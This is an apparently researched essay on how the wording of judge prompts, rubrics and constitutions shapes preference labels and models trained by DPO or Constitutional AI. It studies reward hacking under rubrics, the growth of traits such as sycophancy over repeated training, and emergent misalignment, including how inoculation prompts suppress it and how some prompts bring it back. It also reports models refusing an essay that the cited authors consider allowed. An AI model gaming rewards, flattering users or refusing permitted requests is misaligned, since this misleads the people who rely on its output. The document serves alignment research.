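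Rubric training has produced the opposite contrast. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, each with its own rubric. They divided the criteria into those that reward a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and those that require it to avoid something, such as an error. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid this" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

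This doesn't show that models learn positive instructions more easily. The "include this" criteria carried 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics and the "avoid this" criteria only 8.6%, so adding content could raise the model's score far more than avoiding faults could. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a rubric writer can list what an answer should contain, but can hardly list every way it might mislead or ramble. Whether a criterion is positive or negative is therefore linked to what its author can think of asking for.

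Three strong judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. A developer who tests the effect of a rubric's wording only with that rubric could miss changes like these.

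### How many runs these studies used

The studies that trained models under different principles, rubrics or judges have one limitation in common.

| Study | What differed in training | Models per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Kundu and colleagues | Specific or general principles | 1 of each size |
| Maiya and colleagues | Persona | 1 per starting model |
| Kyrychenko and colleagues | 58 principles or 15 | 1 |
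| Bell and colleagues, *Beyond Preferences* | Source of the principles | 1 |
| Ding and colleagues | Original or altered rubric | 1 per starting model and training set |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | More or less accurate judge | 1 per subject and model size |

Mahmoud and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to run multiple seeds, and that their confidence intervals reflect only variation from the choice of test prompts. None of the six studies compares models trained under equivalent wordings, so none estimates how much phrasing alone changes a trained model.

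A small version of the missing experiment would be feasible on modest hardware. Ding and colleagues ran all their experiments on two A100 GPUs, and for their larger models they trained only a small set of added weights. Training nine models for each of two wordings, and nine more for a repeated wording, would take 27 such runs. The developer should measure the labels first and choose two wordings that produce a clear net shift in them, because if the labels barely change, the experiment would probably need hundreds of runs to detect an effect.

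## Whether wording effects fade or build up over repeated training

Many developers train a model in rounds. They sample responses from the latest version, have a judge label them, train on the labels and repeat. If the judge's instruction is the same in every round, a small wording effect might average out, stay the same size or grow. The outcome depends on whether the wording shifts labels in a consistent direction and on what each round carries over from the last.

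### Flips in both directions

Suppose a judge prefers the more cautious of two responses with probability P, and a rewording then reverses each label with probability e, whichever response it favoured. The label favours the cautious response if the judge chose it and the label stayed the same, with probability P(1 − e), or if the judge chose the franker response and the label flipped, with probability (1 − P)e. The total is

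e + (1 − 2e)P

With P at 80% and a flip rate e of 10%, 74% of the labels favour the cautious response. That is 24 points above an even split, down from 30. Most labels will still favour the cautious response at any flip rate below 50%.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that flip rates of 5% to 20% cover most noise in human preference labels, which would leave the signal with 60% to 90% of its strength. The guide also describes robust DPO, which subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels from the training loss and divides the result by 1 − 2e, where e is the flip rate, to restore the lost strength. This correction does not help against a shift in one direction. If a rewording adds 2.5 points to the share of cautious labels and the developer corrects for a flip rate of 10%, the division turns that increase into 3.1 points.

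The formula assumes that every label is equally likely to flip, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that ambiguous prompts usually produce more disagreement. If flips were concentrated on those prompts, the model would learn weaker preferences there, and its other preferences would be almost unchanged.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random and directional label flips at equal rates. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on Anthropic's public preference data. In some runs they flipped labels at random, and in others they chose which to flip by response length, so that the data favoured shorter responses. The table shows how often the trained model ranked the preferred response in a test pair above the rejected one, where guessing would give 50%.

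| Labels reversed | At random | In favour of short responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Reversing 10% of labels at random lowered accuracy by one point, while reversing 10% in favour of short responses removed nearly all of the model's advantage over guessing. Accuracy doesn't fall steadily in either column, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the gap between the columns at 10% and 20% is much larger. Dr. DPO, a method designed to resist noise, did worse than ordinary DPO once the length-based reversals reached 20%.

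Reward models also tolerate random errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 80.4% on a standard benchmark when a quarter of its training labels were random, and fell to 53.2% only when all were. Shifting the whole rating scale, which favours no kind of response over another, hardly changed the results.

### How one training run can enlarge a shift

DPO has a setting, β, that controls how strongly training holds the model to a reference model, usually a copy made before training began. If training reaches its theoretical optimum, the probability of each response is

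trained probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

For any two responses, taking the ratio and then the logarithm gives

trained log-odds = reference log-odds + (difference in reward ÷ β)

DPO also assumes that the difference in reward between two responses equals the log-odds of the label, so a change in the labels' log-odds changes the trained model's log-odds between the two responses by that amount divided by β.

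Suppose cautious and frank responses each win half the comparisons under one wording, and another wording raises the cautious share to 52.5%. The log-odds of the label rise from 0 to log(0.525 ÷ 0.475), or about 0.1. With β at 0.1, a common value, the trained model's log-odds rise by 1, which multiplies the odds of a cautious response by about 2.7. A model that answered cautiously half the time would now do so 73% of the time. A model that started at 5% would reach only 12.5%, because the result also depends on the reference model's odds.

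This calculation assumes that the labels follow DPO's formula, that the data cover all the responses the model might give, and that the model can represent the optimum and trains long enough to reach it. It also treats 52.5% as an average over many pairs that the model can distinguish only by their caution. A consistent judge gives any one pair the same label every time, so the formula has no finite optimum for a single pair, and a model that memorises its training pairs won't behave as calculated.

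Real runs usually stop after a few passes through the data, well before the optimum. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a study of how training changes models' stances on political topics, reports that a smaller β kept its DPO models closer to the reference. The formula predicts the opposite, so it is a poor guide to how far an actual run will move a model.

Sampling error is another limit. Near an even split, the standard error of log-odds estimated from n labels is about 2 ÷ √n, or 0.063 for 1,000 pairs. Dividing by β enlarges this error tenfold too, so a shift of 1 in the trained log-odds would have a standard error of about 0.6. A small β therefore enlarges a wording effect but does not make it easier to distinguish from chance.

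A strong enough bias can still change a model's output substantially in one run. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, had an AI judge choose the more natural-sounding of two short Chinese essays, then trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 240 of these choices with β at 0.1. The judge picked the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs where its two passes agreed. By the formula, that preference should multiply the odds of the shorter essay by almost 1,900. The prompt asked for about 300 characters, and the median output fell from 237 characters to 75 after training.

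Balancing the lengths didn't fully solve the problem. When Qian used only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 30 characters, the median length was still only 121, apparently because the colloquial style the judge favored tends to be brief. Adding a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred essays brought the median back to 156 and kept the improvement in style. Giving the same term more weight raised the median to 173 but lost much of that improvement. Qian tested only one small model and one judge, and didn't vary the judge's instruction. Still, the experiment shows that a model can pick up a preference from a judge that the developer never asked for, and that the preference can become more extreme in the process.

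### Which stage of training sets a model's values

Bhatia and colleagues compared the effects of fine-tuning on text and training on preference pairs. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on ordinary instruction data, then continued with preference training. Throughout training, they tested checkpoints on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

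Fine-tuning had a large and early effect. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 points, and the share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a dataset of synthetic instructions and answers, raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15. The datasets had the same leanings, with 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples supportive. In a sample of the neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals. The models had apparently learned to refuse from GPT-3.5's responses, in data meant to teach general conversation.

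Preference training on two popular datasets changed these stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which describes DPO better than SimPO, a related method without a reference model. DPO moved no stance by more than 13 points on the three topics in their table, but SimPO raised support for climate action by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally small changes to the data, because the preferred and rejected responses usually differ in style and seldom in the values they express.

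To test this explanation, they had a model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supportive answer was always preferred, DPO raised the Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points. When they reversed the labels, the model moved only partway towards opposition, a stance it had rarely taken before. The DPO formula predicts this resistance because it adds to the reference model's log-odds rather than replacing them. Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model barely changed the stances in either direction.

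These results suggest that the wording of a critique request could matter more than the wording of a judge's question, because the critique request affects the text used for fine-tuning. If the request's wording makes revisions more evasive, later preference training on ordinary data may not undo this. The wording of a judge's question should have more influence when a pair contains an original answer and its revision, since revision is meant to change how harmful the answer is, and less when both responses are equally cautious. Bhatia and colleagues didn't vary any instructions, so both points are inferences from their results.

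### A simple model of several rounds

The DPO formula can be extended to repeated training. Let d be how far the trained model's log-odds have moved from the original model's, and let s be the shift that the wording adds to the labels' log-odds in each round. If the model judges its own responses, its verdicts may change as it is trained. Let k be the change in the labels' log-odds per unit of d. For an outside judge that never changes, k is zero.

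If every round uses the original model as its reference, the next distance is

(s + kd) ÷ β

If every round takes the latest model as its new reference, the next distance is

d + (s + kd) ÷ β

The table uses s = 0.1 and β = 0.1, as in the example above. The values of k are invented.

| Reference model | Judge | d after rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Odds multiplied by, after round 3 | In later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
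| Original | Outside judge, k = 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 2.7 | Stays at 1 |
| Original | The model itself, k = 0.05 | 1, 1.5, 1.75 | 5.8 | Approaches 2 |
| Latest | Outside judge, k = 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 20 | Adds 1 each round |
| Latest | The model itself, k = 0.05 | 1, 2.5, 4.75 | 116 | Runs away |
| Latest | The model itself, k = −0.05 | 1, 1.5, 1.75 | 5.8 | Approaches 2 |

With a fixed reference and an outside judge, every round has the same optimum, so more rounds add nothing once training has reached it. If each round stops early and the next continues from there, the effect may still grow for a few rounds, but only up to its level at that optimum.

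Resetting the reference model after each round removes the limit on how far repeated training can shift the model. Three rounds at a β of 0.1 then have the same optimum as one round at a third of that value. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) derives a similar cumulative reward for a reference that changes at every stage. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that when noisy preferences distort one round's model, using that model as the next reference carries the distortion into the next objective. However, if the developer rewrites the instruction before every round, the shifts may point in different directions and partly cancel.

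When a model judges itself and the reference is fixed, the distance converges to s ÷ (β − k) if positive feedback is weaker than β, and grows without limit otherwise. If the reference is reset, any positive feedback makes the distance grow without limit. It can converge only if feedback is negative, as when a model that has become very cautious starts to mark caution down, and weak enough that the model doesn't overshoot further each time.

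This simplified model assumes that s and k stay constant, that every round reaches its optimum, and that the judge keeps receiving pairs that differ in caution. Such pairs will become rare once nearly all responses are cautious, and the labels will provide less training signal.

### Evidence from repeated training

Mathematical work on related procedures also shows that the effect of a fixed preference can build up. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) analyses a generator that is repeatedly retrained on its own outputs, after a selection step that favours those with high reward. The average reward rises in each round in proportion to how much reward varies among the outputs. Under the paper's assumptions, the average eventually reaches its maximum and the variation disappears. If the wording of a judge's instructions slightly changes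 what counts as high reward, the process will converge on the altered target.

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a model that rewards each of its own responses with the logarithm of the probability it already gives that response. Each round uses the latest model as its reference. They prove that, under certain conditions, the model comes to concentrate on its own most likely answers and its dependence on the starting model decays exponentially with the number of rounds.

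The quantity that decays measures how unsure the starting model was of its favourite answers, not which answers it favoured, so its decay doesn't mean that an early wording effect would fade. In an ideal update with β at 0.1, each round multiplies the log-odds between two responses by 11. If only two answers are possible, one round raises an answer's probability from 55% to 90%, or lowers it from 45% to 10%. A wording effect that moved a model across the halfway point before self-rewarding began would therefore determine which answer the training reinforces. The reward in this theory contains no written instruction, so the theory can't show what happens when a model judges itself by a principle.

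Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) provide the best experimental evidence in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave small and mid-sized open models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, and trained each generation on the outputs of the one before. In ordinary fine-tuning, where each generation started from the original model and learned only from its predecessor's text, traits mostly persisted or decayed. With enough data, they could last for at least 20 generations without growing stronger.

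Growth was fragile. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth generation or later, its score was at least 15 points out of 100 above the first trained model's. When they trained models on free-standing documents, they found amplification in 12 of 270 trials. In one case with chat data, superstitious optimism grew when the initial dataset had 24 examples and nearly disappeared when it had 26. They repeated that run ten times with new random seeds, and the growth never recurred. In the same test on sycophancy, the growth recurred in five of ten runs.

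With DPO, trait growth depended on which model each round started from. The preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. When training continued from the latest model and used it as the reference, traits grew reliably over a wide range of settings, and some reached an extreme. When every round restarted from the original model, growth mostly disappeared. In the one exception, scores stopped rising after the second round.

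The simple model predicts this contrast for positive feedback, where the effect keeps growing if the reference is reset and can settle if it is fixed. The match is only qualitative. No judge read an instruction in these experiments, and always preferring the latest model's response is a much stronger push than a change of phrasing. Each trait score was also based on only 12 questions. Still, the results show that repeated DPO can magnify a trait while the model remains mostly coherent, although its sentences became much shorter. When a trait grew under ordinary fine-tuning, the model's output usually collapsed into repetition or, in one case, strings of emojis.

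Response length also grew over repeated training in a more practical pipeline. *AIPO* (2024) found that several rounds of training on synthetic preference data improved performance but made models more prone to exploit length, which eventually limited further gains.

Repeated training can correct some errors. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated rounds in which new labels from a fixed "gold" reward model improved the trained reward model. The assistant became less able to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Restarting the assistant from its original version each round was the most robust choice. New labels help here because the gold model is correct by definition. But if the error lies in how a judge responds to its instruction, every new batch of labels will contain the same error.

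### When the trained model reads the wording

In research on inoculation prompting, changing a single word in a prompt did change what a model learned. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, use this method to keep a model from picking up an unwanted trait from its training data. They add a short instruction asking for the trait to each training prompt, then leave it out when they use the model. In one demonstration, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with "You always speak in Spanish" in the prompt later answered in English, but often still in capitals.

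Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. A model already told to speak Spanish can fit Spanish answers with less change to its general behaviour, so training puts less pressure on it to speak Spanish in every context.

The one-word test concerned emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are malicious" to the training prompts reduced these answers almost to zero, while "You are evil" had much less effect. The words differ slightly in meaning, since "malicious" implies an intention to harm, but few developers would have predicted such a large difference in effect. In another test, the training data contained a hidden preference for owls. Telling the model that it loved owls or that it hated them blocked the preference equally well, but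 telling it that it loved birds did not. Mentioning owls apparently mattered more than the attitude expressed toward them.

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme developed the same technique in parallel and obtained similar protection, using prompts that explicitly ask for behaviour such as cheating on software tests. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation prompts cut emergent misalignment from about 7% of answers to 0.3% or less. Prompts that asked for the trait worked better than placebo prompts, so the benefit doesn't come merely from adding text.

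Critique requests and judging principles affect a model differently from inoculation prompts. Inoculation prompting leaves the training answers unchanged and adds words that the model sees during training and learns to connect with the behaviour. In Constitutional AI, the model doesn't see the instructions during training, so their wording can affect it only through the data. The large gap between "malicious" and "evil" therefore can't be used to estimate the gap between "less harmful" and "more harmless". It would be more relevant to a developer who leaves the constitution in the prompt during fine-tuning.

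Inoculation can also matter in later rounds, because it doesn't erase the behaviour. Tan and colleagues brought back misaligned answers with "You are evil" and even, to some degree, with "You write secure code". *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt revives the behaviour more strongly if it puts the model in an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training. Similarity in wording or meaning was a weaker predictor. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the inoculation prompts contained an invented word for a quarantined setting. Prompts that negated the instruction or replaced the invented word with English synonyms often still produced misaligned answers, although the effect varied widely between seeds. If a developer samples the next round's data with a prompt that happens to resemble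 the inoculation, the suppressed behaviour could enter the new training set.

### When to expect build-up

Wording effects should build up when one instruction keeps shifting labels in the same direction and each round uses the previous round's model as both its starting point and its reference. Having the model judge its own responses could speed this up. Training every generation from a fresh pretrained model, with the previous generation as judge, is safer because the effect can pass on only through the data and the judge's verdicts. The effect may persist for many generations, but it should grow without limit only if the feedback is strong.

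Researchers have observed this build-up for personality traits and response length. A search found no study that follows two equivalent wordings through several rounds, and Ding and colleagues' models learned from altered rubrics in only one round. No one has published an estimate of the feedback strength k for a judge's phrasing, which would show whether a self-judging pipeline is likely to settle.

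The missing experiment would treat a whole chain of rounds as one observation. If the wording adds the same shift in every round and chance differences between chains are independent from round to round, three rounds triple the effect but multiply its standard deviation by only √3. The experiment would then need a third as many chains, each three rounds long, so it would take about as many training runs as a single-round test. Running the chains with both a fixed and a reset reference would double the number of training runs, but it would show whether the effect stays level with the fixed reference and grows with the reset one.

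## Writing and choosing instructions that depend less on phrasing

Detecting a wording effect in a trained model can take dozens of training runs. Reducing the effect before training takes much less compute, because a developer can test and fix an instruction with a few thousand calls to the judge. No known method makes labels fully independent of phrasing, though, and most of the evidence concerns judges rather than the models trained on their labels.

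### Pretesting on a small sample

It is hard to tell from reading wordings which ones will be stable. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five judge models on a range of judging tasks, using an original prompt and four paraphrases for each task. Wordings that a text-comparison model scored as more alike did not produce more similar verdicts. None of six style features, such as describing the judge's role, consistently improved agreement, and the best wording differed between datasets.

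Survey researchers often test a draft question with cognitive interviews, in which they ask a few people what the question meant to them and how they arrived at an answer. This can show that people understand a word in different ways. A developer can test a judge's instructions similarly by writing four to six wordings, running each one twice on 100 to 200 pairs of responses from the pipeline, and reading the pairs whose verdicts change. The most informative pairs are those that get the same verdict both times under each wording but different verdicts under different wordings.

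A small sample is enough to find common problems. If an ambiguity affects 2% of pairs, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected pair, but it will often miss rarer ambiguities.

Testing several wordings of an instruction costs little. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 19,500 judgements by an inexpensive model cost less than $7. At that rate, testing six wordings on 150 pairs, twice each and with the answers in both orders, would cost about $1.30. Having people review the results would cost far more. Graduate students in the same study took an average of 10.4 minutes to compare two answers of similar quality, so reading 30 pairs on which the judgement changed would take about five hours.

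Disagreement between models can also expose an unclear instruction. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had models write more than 410,000 user requests that force a choice between two values, such as following the user's instructions and giving sound business advice. They used some of these requests to test OpenAI's model spec, a long public document on how the company's models should behave. Three models from different companies read the spec and judged whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with it.

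The judges' majority found fault with all five models' responses in 0.7% of cases when the responses were similar, and in 9.7% when they differed most. If very different responses to a request all break the rules, the rules may contradict each other. For example, refusing a risky question can violate the instruction to assume good intentions, while answering it can violate a safety rule.

The judges often disagreed with each other as well. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of 5,000 responses. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. After reading examples, Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreements to different interpretations of the document.

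In one of these examples, a parent asks for a home science curriculum that avoids evolution and climate change. The response leaves both out but says nothing false. One judge found it compliant, while another held that leaving out well-established theories violates the requirement of factual accuracy. Their disagreement shows the developer that the document doesn't settle whether an omission can make a response inaccurate. In another case, the judges disagreed on whether a simplified example of how banks assess loans needs a disclaimer about financial advice. A sentence on when disclaimers are necessary would resolve that.

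The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so these disagreement rates are not typical of ordinary use. Models may also disagree about a clear instruction because their developers trained them differently. Nor does agreement prove that an instruction is clear. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although Zhang and colleagues argue that the spec calls for presenting any point of view on request.

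The document can also be too coarse to help a judge choose between two acceptable responses. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, some models only refused, while others also suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed both kinds of response. A judge labelling that pair for training would have to prefer one without guidance from the document, so its choice might depend on phrasing.

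### Repairing the wording without changing the requirement

A judge's explanation can suggest which word is causing trouble, but the explanation may not give the real reason for the verdict. Changing the word and running the judge again is a better test. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Surge AI, which supplies training data, does this for each criterion in a rubric. The criterion's writer grades a response by hand and compares the result with the judge's verdict. If they differ, the writer looks for an ambiguity and rewrites the criterion. The writer then edits the response to reverse the correct verdict and checks that the judge's verdict changes too.

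One criterion told a poet to "avoid alliteration", and the judge flagged the words "his heart". The author changed the criterion to specify poetic alliteration, meaning the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds. The judge then gave the right verdict on both versions of the response, the second of which serves as a positive control. Models trained on the company's rubrics improved considerably, but Mehta and colleagues report no comparison with rubrics that had not gone through this procedure, so how much the procedure contributed is unknown.

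Judges often fail the second half of such a test. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 responses that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion and had another model delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. Loose wording is one cause. If a criterion says a response "considers the patient's location", a remark that guidelines differ between regions may earn credit. The wording "asks for the patient's location" is harder to satisfy by accident.

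Fan and Yoon repair criteria like this during training. A model receives the original rubric, the current one and a recent response, and proposes a new description for one unclear criterion. The training system accepts the new description only if it brings the judge's verdicts on held-out responses closer to those of a reference panel by more than a set margin, and if a separate review confirms that it preserves the original requirement.

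The check on held-out responses guards against wording that suits only the examples that prompted the edit. The review of meaning always compares the new wording with the first rubric, because a series of small edits can add up to a large change. Neither check guarantees that the two versions are equivalent. "Asks for" is a stricter requirement than "considers", so the edit preserves what the author presumably meant but changes what the text literally required. The labels should change after such an edit, and a developer should record it as a new version of the instruction rather than a paraphrase.

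This procedure revised between 30% and 61% of the criteria in three medical datasets and made the average criterion 13% to 33% longer. Keeping both the criteria and their weights fixed lowered the final scores by 3.2 points on one test and 4.4 on another. But on the first test, a new model trained on the finished rubrics from the start scored only 9.0, compared with 13.0 for the model whose rubrics changed during training and 10.6 for one trained by a standard method with fixed rubrics. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, a criterion that a judge applies more accurately won't necessarily produce a better model.

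Fixing the criteria in advance can also help when the instruction is as broad as "choose the better response", because the judge may otherwise apply different standards to different pairs. Feng and colleagues had judges write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers. This reduced contradictions when the order of the two answers was swapped by 16%, and contradictions within whole rankings by 11%. They did not test whether it also made the judges less sensitive to rewording.

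### Sampling and averaging over wordings

If several wordings are equally acceptable, a developer can use more than one. Bai et al. and Kundu et al. both sampled from a set of principles when labelling pairs. Shan and Shao call the use of several principles in Constitutional AI "principle ensembling". They suggest it should help because a model trained against one fixed rubric can overfit to that rubric's flaws.

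Sampling among principles differs from sampling among paraphrases because principles differ in content, so each concern's share of the pool determines its weight. The two near-duplicates among Kundu and colleagues' nine statements together guided about 22% of the comparisons. Adding a paraphrase to such a pool doubles the weight of the principle it repeats. A developer can prevent this by drawing a principle first and then one of its wordings.

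Averaging reduces differences between wordings but not a bias they share. Suppose wording w changes the share of cautious labels by

B + d_w

where B is the same for every wording and d_w varies from one to the next. If the d_w are independent and have a standard deviation of 4 points, the average of four wordings has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the average of 16 has one of 1 point. B stays the same throughout. If the judge treats refusals as harmless under every phrasing, and this makes the labels 6 points too cautious, 16 paraphrases will leave them 6 points too cautious.

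Anything the wordings share can contribute to B, including the judge model, the answer format and any word that appears in all of them. The 2022 pipeline varied the principle but kept the same frame around the comparison question, so sampling principles could not reduce any effect of the frame.

Drawing one wording at random for each pair requires no extra calls to the judge. Over a large dataset, it gives the same expected share of cautious labels as asking the judge under every wording and averaging the probabilities. The single labels are noisier, which weakens what the model learns from pairs where the wordings disagree. This weaker signal may be desirable when the instruction doesn't clearly favour either response.

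Subasic and colleagues tested several ways of combining verdicts from their five wordings. The table shows how closely the combined verdicts correlated with human ratings on three datasets, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Dataset | Original wording alone | Most common verdict | Average | Verdict shared by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
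| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Subasic and colleagues recommend the rule in the last column, but it gives no verdict when no answer gets more than half the votes. On tasks with rating scales, this happened in about 41% of cases. Its high correlations may therefore come partly from leaving out the hard cases. A developer could discard disputed pairs in the same way, but if most of them concern one subject, such as medicine, the training data will contain less about it. The average covers every case, so its gains of 0.05 to 0.12 over the original wording are a fairer estimate of the benefit.

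Even these gains may not come from varying the wording. The researchers did not compare five paraphrases with five runs of one prompt, and they acknowledge that repeated judging could explain part of the improvement. They also found that combining verdicts across wordings gave more consistent results than combining them across models, though verdicts from one model share that model's biases.

Voting probably helps preference labels less than ratings. On yes-or-no tasks, the original wording matched the majority of the five wordings in 94.7% of cases, compared with 44% on tasks with rating scales. Voting would therefore change only about one in 20 two-option labels, and some of those changes would be due to noise.

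This can be consistent with the study's main result, a fall in kappa from 0.89 when the same prompt was repeated to about 0.4 when the wording changed. Kappa can be low even when few verdicts change. If a judge answers "yes" to 95% of items under each of two wordings, chance alone would make the verdicts differ on 9.5% of items. If they actually differ on 6%, kappa is 1 − 6/9.5, or about 0.37. Some of the paraphrases also changed the meaning. One asked whether a response was "understandable" and another whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend", which is a higher standard.

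Using five wordings takes five times as many calls as using one. To reduce the number, Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict when the first verdict would match the majority. They calculate that it cuts the average to about two calls, but they do this by taking the share of stable verdicts that the classifier recognises, 69%, and applying it to all verdicts. If only 44% are stable, as on the rating tasks, the average by their own figures would be about three calls. The classifier also needed some 370,000 training examples, so it makes sense only for a very large pipeline. A simpler way to save calls on two-option labels is to stop as soon as three wordings agree.

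A panel of different models can reduce biases specific to one model. Feng and colleagues found that combining the verdicts of three judges reduced inconsistency by 2% to 15% compared with the best judge in the panel. Having copies of one model debate the answers usually increased inconsistency.

### Training a model on several phrasings

If the trained model will read the instruction itself, varying the wording during training can make the model less dependent on one phrasing. In *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?*, Liu and Tang (2026) trained a small Qwen model to write tunes that meet stated requirements, such as a key or a number of bars. A program checked the tunes, so the wording could not affect the reward. They trained one version on a single phrasing of each requirement and another on three, then tested both on a phrasing that was new to them.

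| Model | Familiar phrasing | New phrasing | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.3% | 11.3% | −5.0 |
| Trained on one phrasing | 90.0% | 77.7% | −12.3 |
| Trained on three phrasings | 81.5% | 79.7% | −1.8 |

Training on one phrasing more than doubled the gap between results on familiar and new phrasings, and training on three made the gap too small to distinguish from chance. But most of the narrowing came from results on the familiar phrasing, which fell by 8.5 points, while results on the new phrasing rose by only 2. On a separate test with mixed requirements, the model trained on three phrasings scored 74.0%, compared with 80.7% for the model trained on one. Both models had the same number of training steps, so the one trained on three phrasings had less practice with each, and longer training might recover some of the lost performance. Liu and Tang trained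 each version only once.

This approach is relevant to a developer who trains a judge or leaves the constitution in the prompt during fine-tuning, but not to ordinary Constitutional AI, where the trained model's prompts never include the principle.

### Validating on the data that need labels

A wording that works well on a benchmark may still produce poor labels elsewhere. Ding and colleagues selected rubrics that shifted a judge's choices while preserving its benchmark results, then tested three common safeguards on them. The safeguards were giving the judge two or four example cases with the correct verdicts, taking a majority vote of three judges, and requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark. The table shows how far agreement with human choices still fell, in percentage points.

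| Data to be labelled | No safeguard | Example cases | Three judges | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world questions | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Harmlessness, RMB | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| Harmlessness, SafeRLHF | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

Voting helped little because the rubric biased the judges' choices in largely similar ways. The second benchmark worked best on three of the four datasets but did nothing on the fourth, where the loss was by far the largest. Ordinary edits cause much smaller losses than these selected rubrics, but the table shows why a developer should check a new wording on a sample of the data it will label.

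To compare two wordings, people only need to judge the pairs whose labels changed, because pairs with the same label under both wordings add nothing to the difference in accuracy. Suppose 120 of 1,000 labels change, and people find that 45 became right and 75 became wrong. The new wording has then lowered agreement with people by 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 5.1. At 10.4 minutes per pair, judging the 120 pairs takes about 21 hours, compared with 173 for all 1,000. The people judging them shouldn't know which wording led to which label.

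This method can't reveal mistakes that both wordings produce, so the developer should add a random sample of unchanged pairs. Human labels are also noisy. In Feng and colleagues' study, two people who saw the same pair of similar answers in opposite orders gave inconsistent verdicts about a third of the time, so having two or three people judge each changed pair would make the comparison more reliable.

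### Short rules and explained reasons

A developer can write a principle as a bare rule or explain its purpose. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) explain why Anthropic generally prefers explanation and judgement to strict rules. They grant that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate, but argue that rules can't anticipate every situation and that following one rigidly can defeat its purpose. Anthropic therefore keeps firm rules mainly for cases where mistakes would have severe consequences or where a model's judgement might not be reliable enough.

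Anthropic also expects explained values to generalise better. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. A model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't serve the person might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. The document presents no experiment to support this hypothesis.

Explaining an instruction can rule out a mistaken reading of a single word. For example, a model might read "harmless" as "inoffensive" and prefer a refusal over sound advice on storing bleach. Adding "The aim is to prevent injury, not to avoid difficult subjects" makes that reading much less plausible.

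But an explanation also gives the judge more text to interpret. OpenAI's model spec is long and detailed, and three capable judges still agreed only moderately on what it required. Askell and colleagues expect their document to be unclear or even contradictory in places, and they ask the model to follow the document's spirit there. Following the spirit may be reasonable for a capable assistant, but it makes a judge's labels harder to check.

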